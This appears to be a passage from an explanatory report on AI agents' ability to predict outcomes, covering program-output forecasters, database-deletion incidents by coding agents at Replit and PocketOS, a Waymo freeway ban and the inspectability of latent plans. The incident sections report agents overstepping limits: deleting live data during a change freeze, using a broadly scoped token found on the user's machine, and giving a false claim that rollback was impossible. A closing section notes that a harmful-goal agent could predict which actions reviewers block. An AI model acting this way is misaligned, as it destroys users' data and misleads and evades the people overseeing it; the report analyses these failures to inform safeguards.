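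Lin and colleagues fixed most of this by periodically running the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the forecaster's records. Accuracy then held at 61%, and the bad change fell to 8% of proposals. Testing the top-rated proposals also led to larger gains than testing random ones. Even so, 39% of the trained model's proposals for ordinary language models made those models worse, so using the system without tests would be risky.

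*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model, also called MLE-World, that predicts what a machine-learning program would print if it ran. Its predictions were right for 77.9% of new programs. The agent using the model actually runs a program if confidence in the prediction is low or if the predicted score would be a new best. This rule saved 30% to 40% of the running time across five search methods, with no clear loss of quality.

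The threshold depends on the consequences of a wrong prediction. Programs that crash usually do so within seconds, so the agent can run more of those predicted to crash without losing much time. MLE-World's accuracy was only 53.3% on three tasks missing from its training data. It was least accurate at predicting timeouts, which waste the most time. A wrong prediction here wastes only computing time and can be corrected by a real run, which is true of few planning jobs.

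### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database while working for Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, who had declared a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back, according to the software writer Vanlightly. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature as covering database changes. So the agent made a second bad prediction after the accident, which could have made a reversible loss permanent if Lemkin had not tried the rollback.

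SFist (2025) reports that the agent also said it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, for the reasons given in the section on self-explanation. Nobody has established whether the agent predicted that its command would erase live data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and improving rollback, which protects users even if the agent's judgement stays the same.

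A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database with a single command to Railway, the hosting company. The outage lasted over 30 hours, although Railway eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

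Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was fixing something unrelated when it found a token on the user's machine with access to the customer's whole account. Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours, but the older route the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to every route. PocketOS's founder wrote that the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab says they only appeared unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere.

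The founder, lifeof_jer, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. Like the Replit agent's account, this list doesn't show what the agent considered before acting. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* says that some details of the incident come from the chatbot itself and should be treated with caution.

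These accidents still happen with newer models. In August 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Reports like these don't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many clean-ups go well.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so they act alone from moment to moment. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a video of another trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped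 freeway rides in all its markets.

Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is consistent with the regulator's decision, because construction closures make up too little of the cars' driving to affect the average much, and a car can create a serious hazard in one without injuring anyone.

The case is also relevant to whether these systems can reflect on past decisions. The department noted that the cars kept entering construction zones after an earlier restriction and after corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May. So one round of diagnosis and repair, by Waymo's engineers and software together, did not carry over to new closures. It is unclear from the reports whether the cars failed to recognise the closure, wrongly predicted a clear path, or recognised it and chose badly, and each of these failures would need a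 different fix.

The regulator could decide separately for each type of road whether to trust the cars, and it withdrew them from freeways but left them on city streets. A company can treat a software agent the same way, for instance by letting it delete temporary files on its own but not databases.

### Better foresight and plans that nobody can read

Better foresight could prevent accidents like these. If the PocketOS agent had correctly predicted that its command would erase a company's live data, it would have had a reason to stop and ask. This benefit depends on the agent trying to do what the user wants. An agent with a harmful goal could use the same foresight to pursue that goal and to predict which of its actions a reviewer would block.

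The opposing safety argument is that a plan is harder to inspect if the system never writes it out. An administrator can read a proposed plan, and a critic program can test it, only if it is in a readable form. Valmeekam and colleagues complained that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, but OpenAI could still read that reasoning. Latent planning leaves no text for anyone to read, although researchers have so far measured it in language models only over short distances.

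How much these two arguments conflict depends on the system's design. When GPT-6 Astra read forecasts drawn over a camera image, or wrote a program to predict what the guards in a maze would do, people could inspect the same predictions it used. Dreamer and WM-PPO use predictions only in training, so there is no forecast to inspect when the policy acts.

People can still inspect the agent's actions. Software can hold each command until it passes a check, whether or not the agent wrote a plan. But checking commands one at a time misses harm that comes from a combination of them, for example when one command switches off the backups and another deletes a folder an hour later.
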